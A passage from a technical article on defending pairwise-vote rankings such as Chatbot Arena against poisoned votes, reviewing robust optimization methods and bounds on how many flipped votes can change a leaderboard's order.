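The guarantee for chi-squared balls comes from the variance. The worst-case mean over a small ball is μ + √(2αV), where μ and V are again the mean and variance of the squared residuals. With M votes, setting α to 1.35/M makes this μ + 1.645√(V/M), the usual one-sided 95% confidence limit for a mean. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* develops the idea for models fitted to the same data, which needs a stronger argument because the fit depends on the sample.

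In the three-item example, this radius is 0.045. It allows only 1.6 votes to move from "A beats C" to "C beats A", so it offers no protection against a tamperer who can move five.

### Samples that already contain tampered votes

The guarantees so far assume that the sample comes from the population of interest. In poisoning, a share of it does not. Farhad Farokhi's *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* extends the choice of radius to this case. Each record is genuine with probability 1 − β, and otherwise comes from the tamperer's distribution Q. The distance from the sample to the genuine distribution P is then, with high probability, at most

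sampling error + β · (distance between Q and P).

When the radius equals this sum, the ball contains P, so the trained model's loss on clean data is at most the worst-case loss.

In general, the defender cannot know how far away Q is. Votes are an easy case because any two are at most 2.83 apart, so if 5% are fake, they add at most 0.14 to the radius. But the proof treats fake records as independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover a tamperer who looks at the genuine votes before choosing the fake ones. The printed theorem also uses β for both the poisoned fraction and the chance that the guarantee fails, so 20% poisoned data would come with only 80% confidence. Anyone using the result should keep these two quantities separate, as the lemma behind the theorem does.

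Farokhi replaces the worst-case loss with a simpler upper bound, the average loss plus the radius times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For linear regression, this means penalising large coefficients. He tested the method on data about wine quality, Boston house prices and incomes, using half of each dataset for training. Regularised models did better on clean test data when a large share of the training data was poisoned, but on the wine data they did worse when there was no attack. The attacks replaced features with random noise or changed labels by a fixed rule, so the tests don't show how well the method works against an attacker who optimises the poisoned data.

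DRO can also make poisoning worse. A robust learner minimises its expected loss under the worst distribution near the data, which gives extra weight to records with large losses. Fake records often have large losses. In the three-item example, the single vote for C over A has the weight of 4.15 votes under the worst distribution in the chi-squared ball of radius 0.463, so if a tamperer had planted that vote, the robust ranker would amplify it.

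Robust statistics instead reduces the influence of extreme records. This is a risk for rankings because genuine upsets also look extreme. The two Chatbot Arena votes whose deletion changed the leader were upsets, so a filter that discarded them as suspicious would itself have changed the leader.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, review attempts to combine the two approaches. In 2023, Nietert and colleagues proposed discarding a share ε of the probability before measuring the Wasserstein distance, so that the resulting set contains the clean distribution even if a share ε of the training data is fake. Li and colleagues, who propose a competing method, object that the guarantees of Nietert's method get worse as the number of features grows. They also prove that as the radius shrinks to zero, Nietert's method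 becomes a variant of training on the records with the largest losses, which is the reverse of what a defence against fake records should do.

In 2024 Nietert and colleagues studied training data with both local corruption, which shifts many records slightly, and global corruption, which replaces a few records completely. Their goal was to do well on the clean distribution. This setting is closer to the ranking problem, which has no later test data that could shift. Only global corruption applies to rankings, because nobody can shift a vote slightly.

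Li and colleagues separate the two dangers. Their adversary inspects the clean sample and replaces a share ε of it with anything at all, and the trained model must then cope with a shifted version of the clean distribution. They assume that the loss is convex and Lipschitz in a linear prediction and that the variance of the features is at most σ² in every direction. The labels may be arbitrary. With about d/ε records, up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm comes within a constant times

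‖w*‖ · σ · ζ · √ε

of the best worst-case loss, where w* is the best set of coefficients and ζ the Lipschitz constant. More data does not remove this error. Cutting it in half requires a quarter as many fake records.

The algorithm first replaces the worst case over the ball with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, as Farokhi does, though for these losses the replacement is exact. It then gives every record a bounded weight. The features affect the coefficient update only through a weighted sum over the records, so the algorithm estimates that sum with a robust mean, which limits how far a small share of outliers can pull the average. After each update it recomputes the weights from the raw data, including the fake records. The fake records' weights will be wrong, but the robust mean tolerates arbitrary values for those records. The algorithm provably follows the same path as an idealised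 version that runs on clean data with a small error at each step.

The logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model satisfies these assumptions, but squared loss does not, because it grows faster than linearly and its worst case is infinite when records may move any distance.

For votes, a much simpler argument gives a better error bound, proportional to ε instead of √ε, without a special algorithm. If no vote can have a loss above B, replacing a share ε of the votes changes the average loss of any scores by at most εB. Scores fitted to the tampered votes therefore have an average loss on the clean votes within 2εB of the best possible. The more complex methods are for data with extreme features, which votes do not have.

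Suppose that Bradley–Terry scores on Chatbot Arena differ by at most 3, so that a favourite wins up to 95% of the time. Then B is about 3.05, and three flips can add at most 0.0003 to the ranker's average loss, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a tie. Yet three flips were enough to replace the leader, so a strong guarantee about the loss may not protect the top of the ranking.

### Recovering the true ranking

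Recovery results concern the scores themselves. The condition that Agarwal and colleagues found for recovering Bradley–Terry scores is that, however the items are split into two groups, most of the compared pairs between the groups are untampered. Raising every score in one group by the same amount changes only the comparisons between the groups. If a tamperer alters half of those pairs to match the raised scores, the other half still match the original ones, and nothing in the data shows which half was altered. With 64 models, all compared with one another, altering 32 pairs is enough to hide the true score of any one model, because each model appears in only 63 pairs.

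The same reasoning applies to accounts. If half of them vote according to one set of scores and half according to another, no ranking method can identify the genuine group without outside information, such as a set of trusted voters.

This kind of guarantee does not bound closeness in loss, and it does not need a radius. Its weakness is that it assumes unlimited honest votes on each compared pair. Under that assumption, three flips could never prevent recovery on a fully compared leaderboard, because they affect at most three pairs. But the Chatbot Arena release has an average of only 29 votes per pair of models. With 29 votes, the win rate between two equal models has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the true order of closely matched models would be uncertain even if every vote were honest.

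An operator may settle for recovering the ranking that the untampered votes would have given. This needs no statistics in the simplest case, where every pair has the same number of votes and the tamperer can flip at most k votes. Each flip changes a lead by at most two wins, so a published leader more than 2k wins ahead of every rival must also have led before the tampering. If the three-item example were the published data, A's eight-win lead would mean that A had also led before the tampering, provided the tamperer had flipped at most three votes.
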